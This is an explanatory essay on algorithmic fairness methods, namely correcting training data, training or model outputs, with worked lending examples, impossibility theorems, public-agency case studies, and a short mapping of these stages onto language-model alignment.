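# Correcting data, training or outputs: what algorithmic fairness research suggests about where to intervene in AI alignment

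## Three places to correct a model, and how fairness between groups is measured

Researchers in algorithmic fairness study how automated decisions treat different groups of people and how to correct systems that treat them unequally. The usual examples are models that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Researchers classify corrections by whether they change the data a model learns from, the training itself, or the finished model's outputs. Developers face a similar choice in AI alignment, the work of making an AI system act on the goals and values that people intend, and fairness research may help them choose.

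Suppose a bank trains a model on records of past loans. Each record lists facts about a borrower, such as income and debts, and whether they repaid the loan. The model learns to estimate each new applicant's probability of repayment, called a score, and the bank approves everyone whose score is above a fixed threshold. The bank then finds that the model approves 50% of applicants in group A and only 20% in group B. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a trait such as race or sex on which the law restricts discrimination.

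The gap may come from the old records. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a credit model that might maximize profit while denying loans to creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data encode redlining, the former practice of refusing credit to whole neighbourhoods. A bank that suspects this can edit the records, or give some of them more weight, before training a model on them (pre-processing). It can instead keep the records and change the training, for instance by adding a penalty that grows as the model's predictions depend more on group membership (in-processing). Or it can leave the data and model alone and change the decisions, by lowering the threshold for group B or overturning some refusals of applicants who scored just below it (post-processing).

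A developer's choice among these depends first on access. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), a paper on an open-source toolkit, defines the three categories by what the developer is free to modify. Someone who can alter the training data can use pre-processing, and someone who can alter the learning procedure can use in-processing. Someone who must treat the model as a black box can use only post-processing. The toolkit includes methods of each kind. "Reweighing", a pre-processing method, assigns a separate weight to each combination of group and outcome in the training data. "Adversarial debiasing", an in-processing method, trains the model against an adversary that tries to guess the protected attribute from the model's predictions. "Reject option classification", a post-processing method, takes the cases near the threshold, where the model is least certain, and gives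 favourable decisions to the disadvantaged group and unfavourable ones to the other.

Deleting the protected attribute from the records often achieves little, though it looks simpler than any of these. A model can reconstruct the attribute from the other columns and end up computing much the same function as before. The textbook chapter *Classification* gives the example of browsing histories. A visit to one website may be only faintly correlated with being female, but hundreds of such correlations together identify a person's sex quite accurately.

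### The measures

Whether a correction has worked depends on what the bank measures. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, the model gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.5. Suppose also that the bank knows the outcome even for applicants it refused, which a real bank could not know.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8, approved, repays | 400 | 160 |
| Score 0.8, approved, defaults | 100 | 40 |
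| Score 0.2, refused, would have repaid | 100 | 160 |
| Score 0.2, refused, would have defaulted | 400 | 640 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Here $Y=1$ means that an applicant repays, $\hat Y=1$ means that the applicant is approved, $R$ is the score and $G$ is the group. The main quantities are then simple fractions of the counts.

- The **base rate**, $P(Y=1 \mid G)$, is the share of a group that repays: 500 of 1,000 in group A (50%) and 320 of 1,000 in group B (32%).
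- The **true positive rate**, $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=1, G)$, is the share of good borrowers whom the bank approves: 400 of 500 (80%) against 160 of 320 (50%).
- The **false positive rate**, $P(\hat Y=1 \mid Y=0, G)$, is the share of defaulters whom the bank approves: 100 of 500 (20%) against 40 of 680 (5.9%).
- **Demographic parity** requires the approval rate $P(\hat Y=1 \mid G)$ to be equal across groups. Here it is 50% against 20%.
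- **Equalized odds** requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The model fails on both.
- **Calibration** requires $P(Y=1 \mid R=r, G)=r$ for every score $r$ in every group. The model passes: of the applicants who score 0.8, exactly 80% repay in each group, and of those who score 0.2, exactly 20%.

So the same model is fair by one measure and unfair by two others. A good borrower has a 50% chance of getting a loan in group B and an 80% chance in group A. But the bank can reply that a score of 0.8 means the same thing in both groups, and that it applied one threshold to everybody.

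Each measure has known weaknesses. Demographic parity ignores who gets the loans, so the bank could satisfy it by handing out 500 loans in group B by lottery, only 160 of which would be repaid. *Classification* gives the example of a company that hires from two groups at the same rate, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other, and so gives the second group a bad track record. Equalized odds avoids this problem because it compares good borrowers in one group with good borrowers in the other. But it treats the recorded outcome as the standard of merit, and that record may reflect past injustice. Requiring calibration may change nothing in practice, since ordinary training tends to produce it when the model can detect group membership from the data. In the chapter's check on US census data, an off-the-shelf model for predicting income was close to calibrated for the three largest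 racial groups and for both sexes.

The purpose of the decision can help determine which fairness measure to use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads only to a second look. It favours equal false positive rates for detention, where a false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician reads against a single cut-off. Sample size also matters. Ferrara warns that a gap measured in a small subgroup, such as older women of one ethnicity, is often noise.

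### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

The conflict between definitions of fairness became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had been labelled high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. After the dispute, two proofs showed why both sides could be right. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts that researchers on educational and employment tests had already shown in the 1960s and 1970s that several definitions of fairness are incompatible with one another.

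The shorter one comes from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Let $p$ be a group's base rate and let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of positive decisions that turn out correct. FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR, the false negative rate, is one minus the true positive rate. Then in any group

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

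The bank's approvals have a PPV of 80% in both groups. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5.9%, for group B. If the bank found better data on group B and raised the true positive rate there to 80%, with the PPV unchanged, the false positive rate in group B would rise only to 9.4%. That is still less than half of group A's, because the first factor is lower for group B and the bank can't alter it by changing its model. If the bank instead forced both error rates in group B to match group A's, it would approve 256 good borrowers and 136 defaulters in group B. The PPV there would fall to 65%, so approved applicants in group B would be less likely to repay than those in group A.

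In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, which cover 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If predictive values and false negative rates are equal for both groups, the formula shows that this difference in base rates alone makes the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Most of the gap that ProPublica found is therefore what the formula predicts for a tool that satisfies Northpointe's measure. The gap can still harm defendants who are wrongly rated high-risk, and the recorded base rates may themselves be unfair.

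Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a version for scores, without any threshold. They asked for calibration in each group, for the same average score among positive cases in both groups, and for the same average score among negative cases. Call the average for defaulters $x$ and for repayers $y$. Calibration forces the scores in a group to add up to the number of people who repay. In the example this yields one equation per group:

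$$500x + 500y = 500, \qquad 680x + 320y = 320.$$

The only solution to both equations is $x=0$, $y=1$, which means prediction must be perfect, with every defaulter scoring 0 and every repayer scoring 1. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can meet all three conditions only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, and can come close to meeting them only if one of those cases nearly holds.

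Their theorem holds however the score is produced, whether by an algorithm or by human judges. So correcting the data, training or outputs cannot produce a score that the theorem rules out for the population on which the bank will use it. The bank has to decide which fairness measure it wants before it decides where to intervene.

However, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) pointed out in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that the theorem applies only to a single output, which makes it narrower than its reputation. A system with two outputs, a score and a yes-or-no decision, can have calibrated scores and decisions with equal error rates. In the lending example, suppose the bank randomly picks 162 of group A's 500 high scorers and pools them with the low scorers, then randomly picks 65 of group B's 800 low scorers and pools them with the high scorers. It then gives everyone in each pool that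 pool's actual repayment rate as a score. The scores become 0.80 and 0.35 in group A, and 0.65 and 0.20 in group B. They are still calibrated, the bank can still use a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, and the true and false positive rates are now about 54% and 14% in both groups.

Lending decisions become less accurate, with 443 good borrowers getting loans instead of 560, and 160 defaulters instead of 140. Approved borrowers also still repay at different rates, 80% in one group and 65% in the other. Reich and Vijaykumar look for the most accurate calibrated score that gives both groups equal error rates. They report that their method removed the gaps in error rates on COMPAS while keeping the scores calibrated. The method works only when the available facts about people are informative enough, and it works in fewer cases as one kind of error becomes much more serious than the other.

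*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) disputes that the reconciliation is worthwhile. It traces a common misconception to the same switch, in which people test calibration on the scores but error rates on the decisions. It rejects equal score distributions among people with the same outcome as a goal for risk scores. It prefers calibration together with an equal ability to rank cases within each group, which are fully compatible.

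Demographic parity is also hard to combine with equalized odds or calibration. Under equalized odds, both groups have the same true positive rate $T$ and false positive rate $F$, so the bank approves $0.5T+0.5F$ of group A and $0.32T+0.68F$ of group B. These are equal only if $T=F$, which means that defaulters and repayers have the same chance of a loan. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) concludes that a decision-maker who must satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds despite unequal base rates can only select at random. Calibrated scores must average 0.50 in group A and 0.32 in group B, so their distributions must differ between the groups.

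Smola and Smola prove that no finite checklist of such criteria can certify a model as fair. Each criterion compares the average of some quantity in the two groups. If the groups' data differ at all, a model that passes every test on the list will still have unequal averages for some other quantity, even when base rates are equal. This standard is severe because it counts any statistical difference between groups as a possible violation, including differences that no lender or applicant would care about. Lengthening a well-chosen list does reduce the worst-case difference. Smola and Smola also show that pre-processing is limited when base rates differ, because features stripped of all group information, both overall and among people with the same outcome, have no predictive value left. Partial removal is possible, but the loss grows with the gap in base rates.

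### When people respond to the decision

All these proofs treat the base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, drop that assumption. In their model people choose whether to comply with some requirement, at a personal cost $c$ that varies from person to person, and a favourable decision is worth an amount $r$ to them, which the authors call the stakes. Compliance raises the chance of a favourable decision from the false positive rate to the true positive rate. A person therefore complies if

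$$c \le r\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}).$$

An institution can use this by first randomizing some decisions to equalize the error rates, then setting different stakes for each group so that the same share of each chooses to comply. This makes the base rates equal, which is the first of the two exceptions, so the conflict disappears.

In the authors' example, half of group X would comply without any reward. In group Y, where costs are higher across the board, only 16% would. Stakes of zero for X and of $1/(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$ for Y bring both groups to 50%. With true and false positive rates of 80% and 20%, the stakes for Y would be about 1.67, in units where the average cost of compliance in Y is 1. (Zero is a convenience of the example; a positive reward for X works too, with a larger one for Y.)

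The result moves the inequality from the decisions to their consequences, because the same approval is now worth more to a member of one group than to a member of the other. It does not refute the earlier theorems, and Penn and Patty do not claim that it does. Unequal stakes are unavoidable when one group faces higher costs throughout, but equal stakes can be enough when the groups' cost distributions cross. In one of the paper's examples, equal stakes raise both groups to 84% compliance. In another, they equalize the groups only by penalizing compliance, which lowers both to 16%.

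The idea also applies only where people can anticipate the rule and adjust, as with tax compliance or eligibility for benefits. It does not suit medical diagnoses or past criminal history, which no incentive can change. Even where it fits, the institution would have to know how costs are distributed in each group, and the algorithm in the model cannot observe those costs. The result is an existence proof, not a policy proposal. For a bank whose applicants' prospects depend mostly on wages and illness, the base rates are close to fixed and the original conflict remains.

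### The same stages in a language model

Developers build a language model, a system that learns to produce text, in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict words in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers train it further to shape its behaviour, for example on sample answers or on people's ratings of its replies. Once the model is in use, they may add an output filter, a separate system that checks or blocks what the model produces. Alignment work can intervene at each point, by removing harmful material from the pretraining text, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, or catching bad answers before they reach the user.

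Researchers on social bias already apply the fairness categories to large language models, as the survey *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024) describes. Another survey, *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), gives the most useful criteria. It counts filtering or reweighting the training data as pre-processing. A method belongs to training if it updates the model's parameters, the numerical weights that store what it has learned. Post-processing modifies the generated text, for instance by detecting harmful words and replacing them.

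By these criteria, changing the pretraining data counts as pre-processing, training that changes the weights counts as in-processing, and filtering outputs counts as post-processing. The surveys' categories concern bias, and extending them to alignment as a whole is an inference. The reason for extending them is that developers alter data, weights or outputs in the same way whether they want to prevent stereotypes or instructions for making a weapon.

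Despite its name, post-training counts as in-processing rather than post-processing, because it changes the model's weights. It could be classed as post-processing on the grounds that it starts from a model that has already finished one round of training, and the course text *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning* counts direct adjustment of an existing model's parameters as post-processing. But the access test that Bellamy and colleagues use supports the in-processing label, because a developer who can only query a model through its inputs and outputs can add a filter but cannot retrain the model. The difference also matters in practice, since anyone who copies the weights of a post-trained model also copies the correction, but does not get a filter that runs on the developer's servers.

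A few techniques don't fit neatly into these three categories. Some methods change how a finished model picks its next word without changing its weights. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* puts these in a separate category, "intra-processing", which *FairLangProc* (2025), a paper on a software package for reducing bias in language models, describes as very similar to traditional post-processing. The survey also classes changes to a user's prompt as pre-processing, although they are made after training has ended. Selecting examples for post-training is also hard to classify. It is work on data, but the data are used to alter an existing model, so it counts as in-processing if the test is whether the weights change.

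## The case for correcting the outputs

Many organisations that use a model cannot retrain it. A bank may buy credit scores from a company that keeps its model and training data secret, so the bank sees only one number per applicant. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed that the bank can still satisfy equalized odds if it has each applicant's score and group, and past records of how scores related to repayment in each group. They also proved that if the score is good enough, no other way of achieving equalized odds could do much better.

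### How the correction works

Suppose the bank gradually lowers its threshold for one group from the top of the scale to the bottom. At first it approves nobody, so the true and false positive rates are both zero. At the bottom it approves everybody, so both are 100%. The group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The better the score separates repayers from defaulters, the higher the curve rises above the diagonal, where both have the same chance of a loan.

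The bank can also reach points below the curve by making some decisions at random. If it flips a coin for each applicant to choose between two thresholds, its error rates fall halfway between the points for those thresholds. Making more decisions at random moves the rates towards the diagonal. Each group's achievable error rates therefore form a region between the diagonal and the group's curve, with straight lines bridging any dents in the curve.

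Equalized odds requires the same pair of rates in both groups, so the bank must pick a point that lies in both regions. The best points are on the upper edge of the overlap, which follows the lower of the two groups' curves. The choice among them depends on how much a bad loan costs compared with a missed good one.

Randomness is necessary because a separate threshold for each group only puts each group at a point on its own ROC curve, and the curves may not share a useful point. In that case, the bank has to keep the better-predicted group below its curve by ignoring some of the score's information about that group.

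If the model outputs only yes or no, each group starts from a single point. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the bank keeps a positive decision and $p_0$ the probability that it turns a negative one positive. The corrected rates are

$$\text{TPR}' = p_1\,\text{TPR} + p_0\,(1-\text{TPR}), \qquad \text{FPR}' = p_1\,\text{FPR} + p_0\,(1-\text{FPR}).$$

The bank chooses $p_1$ and $p_0$ for each group, four numbers in all, to minimize its expected loss while making the corrected rates equal. The loss and the constraints are linear in those four numbers, so this is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that software solves quickly.

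Suppose a classifier has true and false positive rates of 0.9 and 0.2 in group A, and 0.6 and 0.2 in group B. The yes-or-no decisions contain too little information to lift B to A's rates, so the bank has to bring A to B's:

$$0.9\,p_1 + 0.1\,p_0 = 0.6, \qquad 0.2\,p_1 + 0.8\,p_0 = 0.2.$$

The solution is $p_1 \approx 0.657$ and $p_0 \approx 0.086$. The bank keeps about 65.7% of group A's approvals and turns about 8.6% of the group's refusals into approvals, choosing the cases at random. Of every 1,000 good borrowers in group A, 600 now get loans instead of 900. Of every 1,000 defaulters in A, about 69 lose their loans and about 69 others get one. The decisions now satisfy equalized odds, but group A is worse off and nothing changes for group B.

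### Using the score, or allowing a gap

The bank can avoid some of this damage by allowing the rates to differ by up to 10 percentage points. It can then refuse 22% of A's approvals at random, and 700 of A's good borrowers still get loans. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, allow such gaps so that their method can handle several fairness measures at once. The method finds the best achievable rates in each group's region, then looks for the mixture of thresholds that reaches them while changing as few decisions as possible. On COMPAS and a census income dataset, it approximately satisfied demographic parity, equalized odds and equal predictive values together while changing few decisions.

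A bank that can see the score behind each decision has better options. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. The bank can satisfy it with one fixed threshold per group and no randomness. Suppose a higher threshold in group A would approve 80% of repayers and 10% of defaulters. In group B, a lower threshold would approve 80% of repayers and 40% of defaulters, and a still lower one would approve 90% and 60%. The table shows the results per 1,000 repayers and 1,000 defaulters in each group.

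| | A: repayers approved | A: defaulters approved | B: repayers approved | B: defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 900 | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| Equalized odds, from yes/no decisions | 600 | 200 | 600 | 200 |
| Gap of up to 10 points | 700 | 156 | 600 | 200 |
| Equal opportunity at 80% | 800 | 100 | 800 | 400 |
| Equal opportunity at 90% | 900 | 200 | 900 | 600 |

Group B does gain under equal opportunity. In the last row, it gains without any loss to group A, and the bank bears the cost of the extra defaults. Hardt and colleagues regard putting this cost on the bank as an advantage, because the bank, unlike the applicants, can invest in better predictions for group B.

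"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" measured lost profit using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, for a lender that makes money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of avoiding default. A single threshold for all races earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit because the lender had to classify everyone as poorly as the group its scores predicted worst. It also made the lender more cautious, so good borrowers in every group found it slightly harder to get a loan.

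### When post-processing is nearly optimal

Despite these costs, there is a theoretical argument for correcting the outputs rather than building fairness into the training. The main one applies when scores are close to Bayes optimal. A Bayes optimal score is as accurate as any predictor could be with the available information. For credit, it is the true probability of repayment given everything in the applicant's file. Hardt and colleagues proved that the best predictor satisfying equalized odds can be computed from only this score and the applicant's group.

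Once the bank knows an applicant's true probability of repaying, the rest of the file doesn't help predict whether they will repay. The bank can therefore imitate any fair predictor that uses the whole file. It draws a random file from people with the same probability and group, and applies the predictor to that file instead. The imitation has the same error rates in each group, so it is just as fair and accurate.

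Real scores are only approximations. Let $\hat R$ be the actual score, $R^*$ the Bayes optimal one, $\hat Y$ the corrected version of the actual score and $Y^*$ the best possible predictor that satisfies equalized odds. Then for a bounded loss $\ell$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(\hat Y, Y) \le \mathbb{E}\,\ell(Y^*, Y) + 2\sqrt{2}\; d_K(\hat R, R^*),$$

where $d_K$ is the largest difference, at any threshold and in either group, between the true or false positive rates that the two scores produce. If those rates never differ by more than 2 percentage points and an error costs at most 1, the corrected score loses at most 0.057 per decision compared with the best fair predictor.

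The guarantee is relative to the best fair predictor, which may itself be much less accurate than the uncorrected model, as it was with the credit scores. If the score is far from Bayes optimal, the bound is too loose to be useful. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) notes a result by Woodworth and colleagues that post-processing can then fall short of the best fair predictor. Hardt and colleagues themselves recommend post-processing only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

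Post-processing also takes no account of why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases with identical statistics for group, outcome and score. In one, the score relies on a stand-in for race, such as the language an applicant speaks at home. In the other, it relies on income, which directly affects repayment. The correction is the same in both cases, though many people would consider only the first discriminatory.

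### Keeping scores calibrated, and treating uncertain cases differently

Correcting for equalized odds generally breaks calibration. Pleiss and colleagues asked how much fairness in error rates a bank could get while keeping its scores calibrated. Their method, often called calibrated equalized odds, gives up on equalizing both kinds of error and equalizes one, or one weighted sum of the two. It measures errors by average scores, as Kleinberg and colleagues did. For a random share $\alpha$ of the group with the lower error, it replaces the individual score with the group's base rate. If $g$ is the chosen error measure, then

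$$\alpha = \frac{g_{\text{worse group}} - g_{\text{better group}}}{g_{\text{base rate only}} - g_{\text{better group}}},$$

where "base rate only" means giving everyone in the better-predicted group the same score.

The loss of information from this method can be extreme. In the lending example with scores of 0.8 and 0.2, good borrowers had an average score of 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B. Equalizing those averages gives $\alpha = 1$, so the bank would have to give every applicant in group A a score of 0.5 and discard everything it knew about them.

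Pleiss and colleagues object to their own method because it makes predictions strictly worse for one group and chooses at random whose information to withhold. They also prove that no calibrated alternative has lower error if the original scores are the best available. In their experiments, equalizing false negatives between men and women on income data widened the gap in false positives. Predictions on a heart-disease dataset needed little change. On COMPAS, the method could not equalize false positive rates because doing so would have required a score worse than the base rate alone. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that in practice it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates.

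Reject-option classification changes only decisions near the threshold, rather than choosing which decisions to change at random. This usually reduces accuracy less, since the model was more likely to be wrong about those cases. But the bank still refuses some borderline applicants in the advantaged group whom it would otherwise have approved.

*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) takes a related approach, letting the system leave some cases undecided and pass them to another process, such as a human reviewer. In the lending example, half of group A and a fifth of group B have high scores. If the bank refers 300 of A's 500 high scorers and 300 of B's 800 low scorers to its staff, each group has 200 high and 500 low scorers left. Because the scores are calibrated, error rates and predictive values are then the same for both groups' remaining applicants.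 The impossibility theorems still apply to the whole process, including the staff's decisions. Referral also sends staff many cases in which the model was fairly confident.

### Two public agencies

Post-processing has practical advantages whether or not it is optimal. It works on a closed model without retraining, and an agency can adjust it later and see exactly which decisions it changed. Two projects in American public agencies illustrate these advantages, both using group-specific thresholds without a lottery.

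The Los Angeles City Attorney's office wanted to prepare social-service plans, as an alternative to ordinary sentencing, for people likely to return with another misdemeanour case. Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, built a model to choose 150 people, roughly as many as the staff could handle. Of the 150 people with the highest predicted risk, 109 (73%) had a new case or jail booking within six months, compared with 4.4% of everyone eligible. But the list underrepresented Hispanic people relative to how many of them returned. Because the programme was meant to help, the team worried most about the people it would miss, so they chose to equalize recall (the true positive rate) across groups.

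The team lowered the threshold for some groups and raised it for others, keeping the total at 150 people. The share of correct selections fell from 72.7% to 70.7%, or about three fewer correct selections. The office could also keep everyone on the original list and add people from underrepresented groups, which would take 218 places. A more ambitious option, with 228 places, set recall in proportion to each group's rate of return, in the hope of narrowing existing disparities over time. The team could offer these choices without building a new model. The team's figures come from past records and do not show whether the plans helped anyone. When the paper appeared, the office was still exploring deployment.

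Purdy and Glass (2020), in *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness*, describe a tool for Oregon's child-welfare agency, where both worked. It estimates the risk that a child who returns home from foster care or other substitute care will be back in care within a year. The agency considered correcting the data, the training and the outputs. The model used more than 500 features, and Purdy and Glass thought it unrealistic to remove every trace of race from them. They rejected changes to training because staff could not easily see how such a correction worked and each new learning algorithm would need its own version. The people consulted on the tool also ruled out setting any child's risk score at random.

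Before correction, the tool rated 34.0% of Black children whose return would have succeeded as above average risk, compared with 20.6% of such children in a combined Hispanic, Pacific Islander and Asian group. The agency replaced the common threshold of 12.75% with 14.57% for Black children, 13.52% for Native American children, 12.43% for white children and 11.00% for the combined group. At this threshold, the ratio between the most unequal pair of error rates rose from 0.61 to 0.82, where 1 would mean equality. The correction changed 4.76% of risk scores across the tool's three thresholds, and accuracy at the average-risk threshold fell from 71% to 70%.

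Part of the gap remains because the correction deliberately avoids randomness. Calibration also became less equal, as the impossibility theorems predict, so staff would need training to interpret the scores. Purdy and Glass warn that their results may be optimistic because they did not test the new thresholds on separate data. Still, the project shows why an agency might choose post-processing even if another method were slightly more accurate. The people responsible for the tool could understand the correction and decide how far to take it.

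### The levelling-down objection

What happens to Group A in the worked example is levelling down, which means achieving equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that this is common in fairness research and rarely justifiable. They imagine a cancer-screening tool that misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white patients. A hospital can relabel uncertain "low risk" Black patients as "high risk", which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Once further relabelling would cause too many false alarms, many fairness methods would close the remaining gap by missing more cancers in white patients.

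The objection is sound, but it applies to the goal of equality more than to post-processing. Equal rates can be equally high or equally low, and developers usually choose whichever equal rates preserve the most accuracy. They lose the least accuracy by changing the outcomes of uncertain cases in both groups, up in one and down in the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran standard examples from two fairness toolkits, one of which changed the training while the other changed the weights on the training data. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods lowered average recall for every group. Moving the correction to an earlier stage would not prevent levelling down unless the organisation also changed the goal.

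Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates for every group instead of equal rates. Post-processing suits this well, because an organisation can lower the threshold for only the groups that fall below the minimum. The toolkit *OxonFair* (2024) lets a developer require, for example, a recall of at least 70% in each group. Those who still want equality can combine it with a minimum. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) suggests a minimum level of expected benefit for all groups, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests a separate baseline for each group to rule out levelling down.

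When predictions are poor, a floor can require many wrong approvals. In the worked example with only yes-or-no decisions, the bank could equalize both error rates without lowering A's true positive rate of 90% only by approving 80% of defaulters in both groups. Some losses are unavoidable when places are limited, and *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates these from needless levelling down. With 150 places in Los Angeles, adding one person means removing another, but the person added benefits. In the worked example, nobody benefited when group A lost loans.

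Meta's advertising system shows how much the wording of a fairness target matters. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta adjusts bids in its ad auctions so that the audience for a housing ad better matches the demographics of the people eligible to see it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that Meta could meet this target by showing the ad to fewer people in the overrepresented group. They ran pairs of identical ads with and without the adjustment, and found that it reduced the demographic mismatch but also reached fewer people for the same money. They then tried splitting an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than Meta's method and cost advertisers less.

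## The case for building fairness into training

Most fairness methods change the training. *FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey of 341 methods that counted more than 200 in-processing methods and only 56 post-processing ones. Part of the appeal is flexibility, since a developer who can measure unfairness as a number can train a model to reduce that number. A more basic reason is that changing the training can affect which facts about an applicant the model uses. Post-processing usually works only with the finished model's outputs, and adjusting those can't recover a useful fact that the model ignored.

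### Repeated training with changing penalties

A bank would ideally find the model with the fewest errors among all those whose approval rates, or error rates, are nearly equal across groups. Ordinary training software cannot handle this constraint directly, because it scores records one at a time and a rate belongs to a whole group. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, convert the constraint into costs on individual records. They begin with a Lagrangian, a standard device for adding constraints to an objective:

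$$L(h,\lambda) = \text{err}(h) + \sum_k \lambda_k\,\big(v_k(h) - c_k\big).$$

Here $\text{err}(h)$ is the error rate of model $h$, $v_k(h)$ is the gap that constraint $k$ limits, $c_k$ is the largest gap the bank allows, and $\lambda_k \ge 0$ is a penalty on any excess. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026), which extends the method to tasks with more than two outcomes, describes a game between a learner and an auditor. The learner picks the model that minimizes $L$, while the auditor picks the penalties, up to a fixed total, that maximize it.

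In each round, the learner trains a model under the current penalties. The auditor then measures the gaps and raises the penalties on the constraints the model breaks, with the largest increases for the worst violations. The rounds stop when neither side could gain more than a small amount by changing its average choice. The result is a collection of models, and the bank picks one at random for each applicant.

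Suppose the bank wants demographic parity between two groups of equal size, and an error normally costs 1. The penalties might add 0.2 to the cost of approving anyone in group A and subtract 0.2 from the cost of approving anyone in group B. Approving a defaulter in B then costs 0.8, while refusing a good borrower in B costs 1.2 more than approving them. In A the two numbers swap. The learner trains on the same records with these numbers as weights. If the adjustment went above 1, approving a defaulter in B would cost less than refusing them, and the software would treat that person as a good borrower. Reweighing, the pre-processing method, also weights records, but it sets the weights once, whereas here they depend on how the previous models behaved.

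In the earlier lending example, the model gave only scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and the bank approved 50% of group A and 20% of group B. Small penalties don't change these decisions. Once the adjustment passes 0.6, the rule with the lowest total of errors and penalties switches to refusing everyone in A and approving everyone in B. The penalties settle around that point, and the learner alternates between the two rules. Using the original rule for a random 77% of applicants and the second for the other 23% approves about 38% of each group. Errors rise from 400 to 580 per 2,000 applicants.

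No rule based on those scores could reach parity with fewer errors. But post-processing could do equally well by approving 300 of group B's low scorers at random. The reductions approach can do better only when the applicants' files contain useful information missing from the finished model's outputs.

A bank that doesn't want to randomize its decisions can try a range of fixed penalties and keep the single model that best balances accuracy and fairness. With two groups, demographic parity requires a search over one number. With four groups, it requires three and equalized odds requires six, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too much computation.

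They prove that the random mixture comes close to the most accurate fair mixture of the chosen type of model. The gap shrinks with more rounds and more data, although the fairness guarantee is weaker for small groups, whose rates are harder to estimate. The method covers any fairness measure that compares averages within fixed categories of people, including demographic parity and equalized odds. It cannot enforce calibration, which compares people with the same score, because who shares a score changes with the model.

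Unlike standard post-processing, the method needs each person's group only during training, which matters where the law forbids using group membership in decisions. In its developers' tests, it matched or beat post-processing, within statistical uncertainty. Its main practical drawback is computing time. Cruz and Hardt (2023) found in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that it took about ten times as long as training the underlying model once.

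### Training against an adversary

Adversarial debiasing suits neural networks and other models trained through many small changes to their weights. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models together. The predictor estimates the outcome, such as whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The adversary estimates the protected attribute from the predictor's output. If the adversary is accurate, the output must contain information about the attribute, so training adjusts the predictor to make the adversary less accurate.

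The adversary's inputs and training data determine which fairness measure is enforced. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the prediction. For equalized odds, it also receives the true outcome, so the prediction helps only if it adds information about the group beyond what the outcome provides. For equal opportunity, the developer trains the adversary only on people with a positive outcome.

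Let $W$ be the predictor's weights, $L_P$ its loss and $L_A$ the adversary's loss. Each training step moves $W$ in the direction opposite to

$$\nabla_W L_P - \text{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A}\nabla_W L_P - \alpha\,\nabla_W L_A.$$

The first term improves the predictions. The middle term removes the part of the first that lies along the adversary's gradient, because otherwise a step that improves the predictions could also help the adversary. The last term makes the adversary's task harder, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly it does so.

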